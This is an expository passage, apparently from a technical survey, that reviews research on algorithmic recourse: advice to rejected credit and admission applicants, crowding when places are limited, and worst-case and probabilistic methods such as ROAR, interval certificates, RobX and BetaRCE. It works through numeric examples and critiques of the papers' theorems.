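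The last test dropped the assumption that everyone follows the advice. On German credit data, when half of the recipients followed it, total effort halved but the success rate fell only from 31.2% to 20.9%. Those who acted were about a third more likely to succeed than under full adoption, because they had fewer rivals.

### Advice that lasts for a set time

That method looks ahead only one round, and many changes take longer. A rejected PhD applicant who is advised to get a master's degree can't use a recommendation that expires after a year. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* argues that advice should either be permanent or carry an expiry date, and it presents a system trained to give advice that works for $T$ rounds.

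They started from the simulation by Fonseca and colleagues and made the applicants more realistic. Applicants could give up after repeated failures, find some features harder to change than others, and wait up to $T$ rounds before reapplying. The system has two parts, both trained by trial and error. One picks a target score for all the rejected applicants in each round, and the other finds the easiest way for each applicant to reach it.

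A system could get perfect reliability by setting targets that hardly anyone can meet. The researchers therefore also rewarded *feasibility*, the share of advised people who carry out the advice and return. Advice to reach the latest cutoff had a reliability of about 0.4 with two standard recourse methods and 0.6 with a third. The trained system could reach a reliability of 0.95, with a feasibility of 0.71 for advice that lasted one round and 0.45 for advice that lasted five. When changes were harder to make, feasibility fell to 0.30 and 0.25, respectively.

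The system also did better than simply adding a fixed margin to the latest cutoff, which had a feasibility of 0.57 for one round at the same reliability. A fixed margin always raises the target, whereas the trained system sometimes lowers it. In one round the cutoff was 0.63 and the system set a target of 0.60. The next cutoff was 0.60, and everyone who had followed the advice got in.

The researchers ran a further test with applicants modelled on the German credit data. The first two rows of the table give their results, and the other two give approximate values derived from those results.

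| Share of advised people | Advice to reach latest cutoff | Trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the advice | 78% | 40% |
| Got a place, out of those who carried it out | 43% | 89% |
| Carried it out and got a place | 34% | 36% |
| Carried it out and missed out | 44% | 4% |

About a third of the advised people got in either way, as expected when the number of places is fixed. With the trained system, far fewer people carried out the advice and still failed, but some of that gain may be illusory. The 60% who didn't carry out the trained system's advice include people who tried for the harder target and fell short, and the reliability measure leaves out their effort.

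Whether a recommendation lasts also depends on how accurate the simulation is. The part that sets the targets trained for 7,000 rounds, so a university with one admission round a year couldn't train it on real applicants. It would need a realistic model of how people respond, built from records of past advice. The training method also doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy is the best one or that the advice will hold.

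### When the budget varies

Sometimes an applicant fails because the budget happened to be small that year. Segal, George and colleagues, in *Better Luck Next Time*, study this case. They start with a lender that has \$6,000 to lend and four applicants:

| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Loan requested | Value to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | \$4,000 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 70% | \$3,000 | 0.625 |
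| 3 | 60% | \$2,000 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 50% | \$1,000 | 0.425 |

The most valuable combination that fits the budget is applicants 2, 3 and 4, with a total value of 1.55. Applicant 1 is the most likely to repay, but their loan would use too much of the budget. The best combination that includes applicant 1 is worth 1.3, so their value to the lender must rise by 0.25, which means raising their chance of repaying to 92.5%. No single cutoff explains these decisions, and advice based only on the predicted chance of repayment would make no sense to applicant 1.

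For future rounds, Segal and colleagues draw 200 possible budgets from past experience and calculate the score an applicant would need under each. They then recommend a score that is high enough under a chosen share of those budgets, such as 90%. In their experiments, this advice was valid 92% of the time for both loans and college places, while advice based on the current budget was valid 82% of the time for loans and 68% for college places. The safer advice required about 21% more effort from applicants for loans and 5% more for college places.

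Advice aimed at 70% of budgets required slightly less change than advice based on the current budget, and was valid more often. An applicant rejected in an unusually lean year may need to change very little, or just apply again. Methods that guard against every change within a set distance of today's conditions miss this because they treat those conditions as typical. But the tests varied only the budget, while the other applicants stayed the same and followed no advice, so the results are of little use for judging the crowding in the 100-applicant example.

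Applicants can also try a different organisation. In Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, a central planner matches rejected people to several lenders, each with limited places. If one lender is the easiest for everybody, people who are advised separately will all be sent there, while the planner sends some to their second choice. When there are at least as many places as people, dividing the places among lenders in the right way can give everyone their easiest option. When there are fewer, some people will miss out whatever the planner does. Competing banks have no such planner, although a national student-loan programme might.

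### Whether to advise only those likely to succeed

In the 100-applicant example, the university could pick 20 of the 60 rejected people, give them a target high enough to be safe, and tell the other 40 nothing. This would spare those 40 wasted effort, as the selection test above suggests.

Evidence from real job markets suggests that advice loses value as more people get it. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) gave unemployed people vacancy information and suggested occupations through an online dashboard, and varied the share of job seekers who received it across regions. Where fewer than half received the advice, it raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5%. A shorter account of the experiment, *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, adds that where more than 75% received it, recipients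 were no better off than the control group.

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports a randomised trial of job-placement help for unemployed young people in France. After eight months, those assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job, but the gains didn't last, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of eligible people who got no help. The study found very little net benefit. In both experiments, people competed for a limited number of openings, though no scoring model was involved.

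The case against selective advice is that people need recourse to plan their lives. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano made this argument in a 2020 paper that draws on moral philosophy. In *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, Olckers and Walsh (2023) point out that the argument implies recourse for everyone. They contrast this with Path to Apple Card, which invites only some rejected credit-card applicants and gives them a list of steps, such as paying off debts. By January 2024, Apple had approved more than 200,000 people who completed the programme.

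Their own model shows why a company's choice of whom to advise may not suit applicants. Suppose a lender gains 1 from a good borrower and loses 1 from a bad one. Without recourse, it accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being good. Now let it set a task that adds 0.2 to the value of any borrower who completes it, and assume that 80% of good borrowers and 40% of bad ones do so. For an applicant whose chance of being good is $p$, offering the task is worth

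$$0.8 \times 1.2\,p \;-\; 0.4 \times 0.8\,(1-p) \;=\; 1.28\,p - 0.32$$

and accepting them outright is worth $2p - 1$. The lender therefore rejects people below 25%, sets the task for those between 25% and about 94%, and accepts the rest. Applicants between 25% and 50% gain a chance they didn't have. Those between 50% and 94% would have been accepted without the task and now have to earn it. The model has no limit on places, so a lender can have reason to be selective even when there is room for everyone.

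In *To Give or Not to Give?*, Chen, Estornell and colleagues (2025) study a different motive for withholding recourse. People can use recourse advice to learn how the system decides and then game it, especially if they share what they learn. In the model, decision makers therefore often withhold recourse, which leaves the population worse off and hurts sensitive groups in particular. Subsidising recourse makes decision makers offer it more often.

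Wasted effort is a better reason to warn people than to withhold information from them. Whether a one-in-ten chance justifies a year of evening classes depends on what else the person could do with the year, and they know that better than the university does. Fonseca and colleagues suggest telling applicants what their chance of success will be if they make certain changes by a certain date. They also suggest adjusting the number of places, where possible, to keep the cutoff steady.

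When a university tells applicants their chance of admission if they reach a target, it has to account for everyone else who gets the same advice. If the target is high enough to free 20 places, the chance is 100% when 20 people reach it and 50% when 40 do. To estimate the chance accurately, an organisation would need records of how many people acted on its earlier advice.

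## Worst-case guarantees: recourse valid for every model in a set

A bank rarely knows what its next model will be, but it may know roughly how far that model could differ from the current one. *Robust recourse* is advice that, if followed, would get the applicant the loan under any model within that limit.

Most of the research treats the calculation as a contest in which the method picks the advice, and then an adversary who has seen it picks the model in the allowed set that scores the applicant lowest. Real banks don't retrain their models to work against one applicant, but the adversary is useful because advice that passes the worst model in the set also passes all the others.

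In the two-feature example, the applicant is at (0.5, 0.5), the threshold stays at 2, and each weight can fall from 1 to as low as 0.6. The worst-case score is then $0.6x_1 + 0.6x_2$, so the features must add up to at least 3.33 to reach the threshold. The nearest such point is (1.67, 1.67), at a distance of 1.65, compared with 0.71 if the weights stay at 1.

Suppose instead that the weights can change by 0.4 in total. The adversary does the most damage by taking all of it off the weight on the larger feature, so the worst score is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.4\max(x_1, x_2)$. Now (1.25, 1.25) is enough, at a cost of 1.06. The cost depends heavily on both the size of the limit and what it limits:

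| Limit | Advice if it applies to each weight | Cost | Advice if it applies to the total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 0.71 | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | (1.25, 1.25) | 1.06 | (1.11, 1.11) | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.65 | (1.25, 1.25) | 1.06 |
| 0.6 | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.83 | (1.43, 1.43) | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | (5, 5) | 6.36 | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.65 |
| 1.0 | none | – | (2, 2) | 2.12 |

With a limit of 1.0 on each weight, the adversary can set both weights to zero, and no amount of effort helps.

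### ROAR

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, added an adversary to the search method of Wachter and colleagues. Their method, ROAR, solves

$$\min_{x''} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \ell\big(f_{w+\delta}(x''),\, 1\big) + \lambda\, c(x, x'')$$

where $x''$ is the recommended set of features, $\delta$ is a change to the weights $w$, and $\Delta$ is the allowed set of changes. The penalty $\ell$ shrinks as the score rises, $c$ is the cost, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost counts. The algorithm starts from the applicant's current features and repeats two steps until the total stops changing:

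1. Find the change in $\Delta$ that gives the current recommendation the largest penalty.
2. Move the recommendation a small step in the direction that most reduces the penalty plus the cost under that changed model.

In the two-feature example, the worst weights stay at 0.6 throughout, so ROAR amounts to an ordinary search against a stricter model.

ROAR penalises rejection but doesn't guarantee acceptance. If $\lambda$ is too large, even the current model can reject the recommended recourse, so Upadhyay and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ for which the current model accepted the most recourses.

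For a neural network, ROAR first uses LIME, which samples points around the applicant, records the network's output at each and fits a linear model to the results. ROAR then guards against changes in this linear model, which can approximate the network poorly. On credit data, the network rejected 22% of ROAR's recourses before any update.

Upadhyay and colleagues also give two theorems, but neither is much help. One gives a minimum probability that an update will invalidate ordinary recourse. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the update, and the theorem's conditions allow an update of zero, which can't invalidate anything. Even then, if the average score is one standard deviation from the threshold and the free parameter $\beta$ is 2, the formula gives a minimum of 12%, so the theorem can't be right as stated.

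The other theorem limits the extra cost of robust recourse. With probability $1 - \eta'$,

$$c(x'', x) \le c(x', x) + \frac{\alpha\,(w+\delta)^\top \mu}{\lambda \|w+\delta\|} + \sqrt{\frac{D^2}{2}\log\frac{1}{\eta'}}$$

where $x'$ is the ordinary recourse, $\mu$ is the average applicant, $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1, and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two applicants. At 95% confidence the last term alone is $1.22D$. If cost is distance, no recourse can cost more than $D$ anyway, so the bound says something only when the middle term is negative.

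The experiments are more convincing. Upadhyay and colleagues scaled the features to a standard deviation of 1, set the limit on weight changes to 0.1 and tested three updates: a corrected version of the German credit data, a later period in a set of 2,102 Californian small-business loans, and a switch between two Portuguese schools with 649 students in total. The table shows the average cost of recourse and, in brackets, the share that the new model accepted.

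| Update | Model | Integer program | Gradient search | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, corrected data | Logistic regression | 0.85 (53%) | 1.02 (54%) | 3.13 (94%) |
| Credit, corrected data | Neural network | 0.38 (31%) | 0.55 (47%) | 1.83 (72%) |
| Business loans, later period | Logistic regression | 1.50 (16%) | 3.57 (31%) | 3.14 (98%) |
| Business loans, later period | Neural network | 1.39 (65%) | 3.78 (52%) | 4.90 (97%) |
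| Students, other school | Logistic regression | 5.29 (43%) | 8.37 (29%) | 10.88 (67%) |
| Students, other school | Neural network | 9.02 (83%) | 10.09 (48%) | 21.05 (97%) |

ROAR's recourse stayed valid after the update more often in every row. Upadhyay and colleagues write that this didn't substantially raise the cost, but that is hard to reconcile with the credit figures, where ROAR cost about three times as much as the gradient search. They could test causal recourse only on the credit data, where it stayed valid 93% of the time with logistic regression, at a cost of 4.73. Adding ROAR raised the validity to 100% and the cost to 6.77.

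### Finding the cheapest robust advice

ROAR's high costs could come from requiring robustness or from a search that misses the lowest-cost recourse. In *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari give the first algorithm that provably finds the best robust recourse when each model weight can change by up to a fixed amount $\alpha$. The proof covers linear models, including those such as logistic regression that turn a weighted sum into a probability.

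Their adversary lowers the weight on every positive feature and raises the weight on every negative one. Suppose an applicant starts at (−1, 0.5) and each weight can move by up to $\alpha = 0.4$ from 1. The worst weights are then 1.4 on $x_1$ and 0.6 on $x_2$. Raising $x_1$ adds 1.4 per unit to the worst-case score until $x_1$ reaches zero. Beyond that, the adversary lowers the weight on $x_1$ instead, and each further unit adds only 0.6. The algorithm therefore raises $x_1$ to zero first, recomputes the worst model and continues until further improvement isn't worth its cost. If a feature's weight is no larger than $\alpha$, the adversary can cancel it, so the algorithm never raises that feature above zero. When features are scaled so that zero is the average, applicants are advised to improve their below-average features first.

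*Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) does the same for a limit on the total change. The adversary puts the whole change on the weight of the applicant's largest feature, so with $d$ features there are only $2d$ candidates for the worst model. For each candidate, the algorithm finds the best advice among those for which that candidate is the worst model, then keeps the best result overall.

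They state the theorem for many ways of measuring the total change in the weights, but the argument works only for the sum of the absolute changes. Suppose the limit of 0.4 applies to the Euclidean length of the change. The adversary can then lower both weights by 0.28, which gives someone at (1.25, 1.25) a score of 1.79, compared with 2 if the adversary lowers one weight by 0.4. The mistake doesn't affect their experiments, which use the sum.

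The table compares the exact algorithms with ROAR for logistic regression. It shows the *price*, which is the penalty under the worst allowed model plus $\lambda$ (here 0.1) times the cost.

| Limit on the change | Credit, exact | Credit, ROAR | Business loans, exact | Business loans, ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for each weight | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 in total | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
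| 0.5 for each weight | 1.12 | 1.54 | 0.53 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 in total | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.32 | 1.25 |

Some of ROAR's cost was therefore avoidable. Both papers attribute it to the problem being non-convex, which means a search can get stuck at an answer that is only locally best. That seems wrong for logistic regression with the usual penalty, because the penalty is convex for each model and the maximum of convex functions is convex. The more likely cause is that the worst weights switch suddenly at zero, a point that a search with fixed steps can keep overshooting.

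Replacing the limit on each weight with a limit on the total change also lowers the price, but only because it allows fewer models. For neural networks, prices ran from 63 to 101 with a limit on each weight, and from 0.2 to 4.3 with the exact algorithm for a limit on the total. The networks had more than 25,000 weights, and an adversary who can shift every one of them by 0.1 can probably make the network reject almost anyone.

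Kyaw and colleagues also found that the exact algorithms changed far fewer features than ROAR, which changed every feature when $\lambda$ was very small. None of these methods handles categorical features directly. One feature in the credit data combines sex and marital status, and the researchers round the recommended values to a single category afterwards. This rounding does not prevent the advice from changing the applicant's sex.

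### Adding a forecast of the next model

A bank sometimes has an idea of where its model is heading, for example because it plans to tighten lending. Kayastha and colleagues let the method use such a forecast without relying on it completely. They define two kinds of shortfall. *Robustness* is how much worse the advice does against the worst allowed model than the best robust advice would. *Consistency* is how much worse it does under the forecast than the best advice for that forecast. In both cases lower is better. The method minimises

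$$\beta \cdot \text{robustness} + (1 - \beta) \cdot \text{consistency}$$

so a $\beta$ of 1 ignores the forecast and a $\beta$ of 0 trusts it fully. The proof of optimality covers only these two extremes.

Suppose the bank forecasts weights of 1.2 and 0.6. If it trusts the forecast, it tells the applicant to reach (1.23, 0.87), at a cost of 0.82. If the weights turn out to be 0.6 and 1.2, that applicant scores 1.78 and the bank rejects them. The point halfway between this advice and the robust advice, (1.45, 1.27), costs 1.22. The bank would accept it under either set of weights, but would reject it if both weights fell to 0.6.

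In the experiments, giving up a little robustness usually improved consistency a lot. Giving up a little consistency also improved robustness, but by less. When the method relied fully on the forecast, its results got worse quickly as the forecast error grew.

Kyaw and colleagues object that nobody has explained how to produce reasonable forecasts. Kayastha and colleagues suggest predicting how applicants will respond to the advice and how their responses will change the next model. Hardt's two-refit calculation could produce such a forecast when applicants' responses follow a steady pattern.

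### Certificates for neural networks

*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) checks a network directly instead of using a linear approximation. It replaces every weight with an interval, such as 0.95 to 1.05 in place of 1, and calculates the lowest score the network could give. If that score reaches the threshold, the recourse has a *certificate*, a proof that every network inside the intervals accepts it.

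One of their examples is a network with two hidden units. The first passes on $x_1$, the second passes on $x_2$, and the output is the first minus the second, with a threshold of zero. An applicant at (1, 2) scores −1, and raising $x_1$ to 2.1 gives a score of 0.1. Now let every weight move by 0.05, including the zero weights that link each feature to the other unit:

1. The first unit's value is at least 0.95 × 2.1 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.895.
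2. The second unit's value is at most 0.05 × 2.1 + 1.05 × 2 = 2.205.
3. The output is at least 0.95 × 1.895 − 1.05 × 2.205 ≈ −0.52.

Some network in the set would reject this applicant, so the recourse is not certified. With $x_2$ at 2, the lowest output is $0.85x_1 - 2.3$, so the applicant needs to raise $x_1$ to 2.71. The required change in $x_1$ grows from 1 to 1.71, although no weight moved by more than 0.05.

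In larger networks, units switch on and off as the weights change, so Jiang and colleagues use an optimisation solver to find the lowest output. They get certified advice in two ways. One is to run an existing recourse method repeatedly, searching further from the applicant each time, until its advice passes the test. The other is to find the nearest real person in the training data whose features pass the test, which always works if such a person exists.

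They tested these methods on four datasets with small networks. The table gives the results for home-equity credit lines, including how often 15 retrained networks accepted the recourse.

| Method | Cost | Accepted after retraining | Certified for changes of 0.02 | Certified for changes of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest accepted point | 0.014 | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Real record with a confident prediction | 0.078 | 100% | 40% | 0% |
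| ROAR | 0.454 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nearest point, certified for 0.02 | 0.031 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Nearest point, certified for 0.04 | 0.049 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nearest real record, certified for 0.04 | 0.150 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

ROAR's advice required nine times as much change as certified advice that was just as safe. However, the certified points requiring the least change tended to be unlike anyone in the data, so a slower search was used to find certified points among real records. That search took 33 seconds for 20 applicants at the smaller limit and 671 seconds at the larger one. These networks had only two hidden layers of 6 to 20 units, and the checking problem is NP-complete, so the search could be impractical for large networks.

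The researchers chose the limits by experiment. If the bank only adjusts its existing network, it can repeat the adjustment on a sample of new data and measure how far the weights move. Adjusting on 10% of the new data gave the limit of 0.04. Training a new network from scratch can move the weights any distance, so for that case they raised the limit until every recourse in a validation sample stayed valid under a batch of retrained networks, and 0.02 was enough.

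The certificate doesn't cover those retrained networks, which may lie far outside the intervals. Recourse must lie some distance past the boundary to pass the test, and that margin was large enough in practice. The 100% in the table is an experimental result, as is the 100% for the uncertified method that picks confident real records.

### Worst-case distributions and worst-case data

The worst model in a set may also be very unlikely. Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Recourse Action*, treat the next model's weights as random and look for the advice that is least likely to end in rejection, given a limit on effort. The true distribution is unknown, so they minimize the highest probability of rejection across all distributions whose average and spread are close to the bank's estimates.

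If the average and spread match the estimates exactly, the highest possible probability of rejection is

$$\frac{s^2}{m^2 + s^2}$$

where $m$ is the average margin by which the applicant clears the threshold (if positive) and $s$ is its standard deviation. Suppose the weights in the two-feature example vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Someone at (1.25, 1.25) has an average margin of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.18, so their chance of rejection is at most 11%. It would be 0.2% if the weights followed a normal distribution. Someone at (1, 1) has an average margin of zero, and the method can promise them nothing.

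To estimate the average and spread, Nguyen and colleagues trained 100 logistic regressions on random samples of the original data. They then tested the advice on 100 models trained on samples of shifted data. On the credit data, 99% of the new models accepted the advice at a cost of 1.62, compared with 94% at 3.88 for ROAR. On the business loans, both methods reached 100%, at a cost of 1.74 for theirs and 3.10 for ROAR. The estimates came only from resampling old data, so they didn't reflect the direction of the shift, and a larger shift could easily exceed them.

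*Robust Bayesian Recourse* (2022) applies the limit to data instead of weights. It samples points near the decision boundary, labels them with the current model and recommends a point where acceptance is much more likely than rejection given the labels nearby. The adversary can move the sampled points by a limited amount, and the method chooses the recommendation that does best under the worst such move. It doesn't need a linear approximation of the model, so it should suit complex models. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, it needed much less computation than ROAR, but retrained networks accepted only 59% of its recourses on the home-equity data. Kayastha and colleagues found that it beat their algorithm only when the linear approximation was extremely poor.

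### Who chooses the set

In practice, the decision maker's developers choose the size of the set, because methods such as interval certificates need access to the model and its training data. A larger set means more work for the applicant. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* that no single size suits everyone and that the choice should take account of the people affected. They also criticise the worst-case approach as too cautious, because it judges any advice by the model in the set that is worst for that advice. They instead shift a linear approximation of the model towards the accepted region and run an ordinary recourse method on the result, which makes it easier to add rules about what people can change.

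The adversary can also pick a different worst model for each applicant, although the bank will adopt only one. One applicant's advice may have to remain valid if the weight on income falls, while another's has to remain valid if it rises.

The same limit on weight changes allows different sets of rules depending on how the features are measured. In the two-feature example, suppose the bank measures each feature as its distance above 1. The current rule is then written $z_1 + z_2 \ge 0$ but approves the same applicants. If each weight can fall by 0.4 and the threshold stays fixed, an applicant at the old (1, 1) has $z_1 = z_2 = 0$ and passes whatever the weights are. The cost of guaranteed recourse falls from 1.65 to 0.71. If the threshold can also rise by 0.4, the cost is 2.12 with the original measurements and 1.18 with the new ones. An applicant therefore can't judge the guarantee from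 the 0.4 limit alone.

It is better to start from the models the bank might plausibly adopt. *ElliCE* (2026) uses the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the current one, and approximates it with an ellipsoid so that a formula gives the worst score. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together among past borrowers. Weights of 1.4 and 0.6, or the reverse, then predict repayment about as well as weights of 1 and 1, because the two features carry much the same information. Weights of 0.6 and 0.6 predict it less well, because with a threshold of 2 they would reject many good borrowers. Someone who improves both features equally and reaches (1, 1) scores 2 under all the plausible models and needs no extra margin. Someone who reaches (1.5, 0.5) scores only 1.6 under weights of 0.6 and 1.4. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) works with a finite list of competing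 models, which suits a bank that has already narrowed its choice to a few.

However, accuracy on today's data is no guide to how new data will change the model. If the new model is outside the set, the guarantee no longer applies. For example, someone at (1.25, 1.25) is protected against a total change of 0.4 in the weights. If both weights fall by 0.25, they score 1.88 and the bank rejects them. Weights of 1.2 and 0.6 are also outside the set, but they give this person 2.25, which is enough for approval. On the business loans, Kyaw and colleagues found that ROAR sometimes offered a better trade-off than their exact algorithm under a model trained on later data. They suggest that this model lay well outside their set.

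An update made in response to gaming is likely to move the model outside a small set. In the psychiatric-leave example, the weight on the examination answers fell by nearly its full value. If both weights in the two-feature example can fall that far, no robust recourse exists. But a bank that knows that only $x_2$ is open to gaming could use a set in which the weight on $x_2$ can fall to zero and the other weight stays fixed. The applicant would then need to raise $x_1$ to 2, at a cost of 1.5. That is less than the 1.65 needed to protect against a drop of 0.4 in both weights, and it directs the applicant's effort to the feature that matters.

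### Whether costlier advice helps the applicant

A stricter guarantee leaves some people with no advice. If the applicant in the two-feature example can only make changes with a cost of up to 1, ordinary recourse exists but neither robust version with a limit of 0.4 does. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) measures a similar effect when the causes are uncertain and the advice has to work under a family of causal models. Requiring success under every model can rule out all the actions open to a person. With 20 models, a version that required success under 60% of them by weight found recourse for 100 people, compared with 95 at 80% and 38 at 90%.

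Those who do get robust advice may not save any effort by following it. Suppose the applicant takes the ordinary advice and then finds that the weights are 1.2 and 0.6. Making up the difference brings the total effort to 0.86, including 0.15 for the second move, which is about half the 1.65 that robust advice requires. Even if both weights have fallen to 0.6, continuing to (1.67, 1.67) brings the total to 1.65, the same as going there directly.

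Robust advice spares the applicant a second rejection and the wait that follows. That matters a great deal to someone who needs the loan to buy a particular house, or whose qualification takes years and can't be added to later, but less to someone who can reapply next month with fresh advice. The calculation also assumes that the first round of work still counts under the new model, which is true of extra savings but not of changes to a feature that the new model ignores.

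As with limited places, the applicant can judge this better than the decision maker. A bank could therefore give both targets, explain which updates the higher one protects against and let the applicant choose. None of these papers tests how people respond to such a choice.

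## Probabilistic guarantees, and how they fare under other kinds of update

A worst-case guarantee requires applicants to protect themselves against models that the bank will almost certainly never adopt. The alternative is advice that works under most of the models it might adopt. In the two-feature example, suppose each weight in the next model will vary independently around 1, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. An applicant who moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.10, 1.10), a distance of 0.85, has a 90% chance of acceptance. Moving to (1.20, 1.20), a distance of 0.99, raises the chance to 99%. No point is safe against every possible pair of weights, because a normal distribution is unbounded.

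A real bank has to estimate this distribution, so the guarantees usually contain two numbers, as in "at least 90% of future models will accept this person, with 95% confidence". The 90% is the minimum share of future models that will accept the person, and the 95% is how sure the bank can be of that share from limited evidence.

*Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2023) offers a different kind of guarantee, for cases where the model stays fixed but the applicant carries out the advice imprecisely. Suppose an applicant aims for (1, 1) but misses on each feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. They fall short of the threshold half the time. Aiming for (1.05, 1.05) raises their chance of meeting it to 92%. But as the retraining example showed, a margin of that size doesn't protect them if the bank changes the weights to 1.2 and 0.6.

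### Stability scores

Some methods try to judge from the current model alone whether a later one will also accept a recourse. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, study models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. Such a model's score jumps when a feature crosses a cutoff in one of the trees, and retraining can move the cutoffs. After they removed one record from a German credit dataset and retrained, the new models rejected 27% of the recourses from two least-cost methods.

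Their remedy, RobX, samples 1,000 random points close to the recommended one and calculates a *stability score*:

$$R(x) = \text{average of } M(x') - \text{standard deviation of } M(x')$$

Here $M(x')$ is the model's score at each nearby point $x'$, on a scale from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.5. If every nearby point scores 0.8, the stability is 0.8. If half score 1.0 and half score 0.4, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the stability is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. When a recommendation's stability is below a chosen minimum $\tau$, RobX moves it in small steps towards a real, accepted record whose stability is at least $\tau$, until the recommendation's stability also reaches $\tau$.

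Dutta and colleagues prove a limit with the same form as that of Nguyen and colleagues. The chance of rejection after an update is at most

$$\frac{V^2}{V^2 + (\tau - 0.5)^2}$$

where $V$ caps how much a record's score varies from one future model to another, measured as a standard deviation. With $V = 0.1$, a stability of 0.7 limits the chance of rejection to 20%, and a stability of 0.9 limits it to 6%. But the current model doesn't reveal $V$. The proof also assumes that the average future score is above the stability score, and it covers only real records, not the points between them that RobX often recommends.

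RobX nonetheless did well in tests. The researchers trained a model on half of a home-equity credit dataset and retrained on the other half. The new models accepted 30% of the recourses from one least-cost method and all of those from RobX, but RobX raised the average cost from 0.21 to 1.52. Requiring a score of 0.7 instead of 0.5 achieved 92% acceptance at a cost of 0.59, though the recommended profiles looked much less like real applicants.

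For neural networks, Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, use a similar score:

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(m(x_i) - \gamma\,\|x - x_i\|\big)$$

The current network gives the nearby point $x_i$ a score of $m(x_i)$, and $\gamma$ caps how fast any future network's score can change with distance. They prove that the future score $M(x)$ satisfies

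$$\Pr\big(M(x) \ge R(x) - \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \exp\!\Big(\frac{-k\epsilon^2}{8(\gamma_m + \gamma)^2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $\gamma_m$ is the same cap for the current network and $\sigma$ is the spread of the nearby points. The probability approaches 1 as $k$ grows, which looks impressive until one asks how sampling more neighbours could reveal anything about retraining. It can't. The theorem assumes that, averaged over the area around $x$, every possible future network differs from the current one by less than half of $\epsilon$. That assumption rules out most of the risk in advance, and the probability mainly covers bad luck in the choice of neighbours.

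The penalty is also large. Suppose there are 20 features scaled from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.1 as in their experiments, and the score can change by up to 2 per unit of distance. The penalty then averages 0.88, so even a point whose neighbours all score 1.0 has a stability of 0.12.

In practice, Hamman and colleagues replace the penalty with the observed difference between the scores at $x$ and $x_i$, and they acknowledge that this version has no such guarantee. It still worked well on the home-equity data, where networks retrained from new random starts accepted 98% of its recourses, at an average cost of 1.02. The retrained networks accepted 39% of the least-cost recourses, at an average cost of 0.40, and 93% of ROAR's, at 1.69.

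### How many models must agree

A bank can estimate more directly how many future models will accept someone by training a sample of such models. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) introduces a method, BetaRCE, that does this. The bank chooses the kinds of update to cover, such as retraining on resampled data, trains a set of models using those updates, and checks how many of them accept the recommended point.

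Suppose all $n$ models accept it. If the true share of accepting models were only 90%, the chance of a unanimous vote would be $0.9^n$. This is 5.2% for 28 models and 4.7% for 29, so 29 unanimous models support a claim of "at least 90%" with 95% confidence. In general, to support a share $s$ with confidence $c$, the bank needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1 - c)}{\ln s}$$

A single rejection raises the number considerably:

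| Share of future models | Models needed if all accept | Models needed if one rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

BetaRCE uses a Bayesian version of this calculation. It starts from a Beta distribution with parameters ½ and ½, which describes what the bank believes about the share before any test. Each acceptance adds 1 to the first parameter and each rejection adds 1 to the second. The guaranteed share is the value that the resulting distribution exceeds with 95% probability. The starting distribution favors shares near 0% and 100%, so a unanimous vote counts for more, and 18 models are enough for 90%. Stępka and colleagues used 32, which by this formula supports about 94%. One rejection among the 32 lowers the figure to about 88%, so a 90% guarantee needs all of them to agree. (A reference table in the paper is more cautious.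 It gives 90.5% for 36 unanimous models, where the formula gives about 95%.)

The calculation is correct if the bank picks the point before seeing the votes. But BetaRCE tries many points around the original advice and keeps the closest one that passes, so it tends to find points that all 32 models only just accept and that a 33rd could easily reject. After a unanimous vote, the formula gives an expected share of accepting models of 98%. When Stępka and colleagues tested the advice on new models with the same kinds of update, the share was between 85% and 94%, averaged over datasets. In three of the six settings it was below the promised 90%. They attribute the shortfalls they discuss to the 5% chance of error, but selection probably matters more. A bank could check the chosen point by testing it on a second set of models.

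The guarantee also covers only the updates the bank sampled. In one setting, advice tested against new random seeds stayed valid 92% of the time under new seeds and 81% of the time under resampled data.

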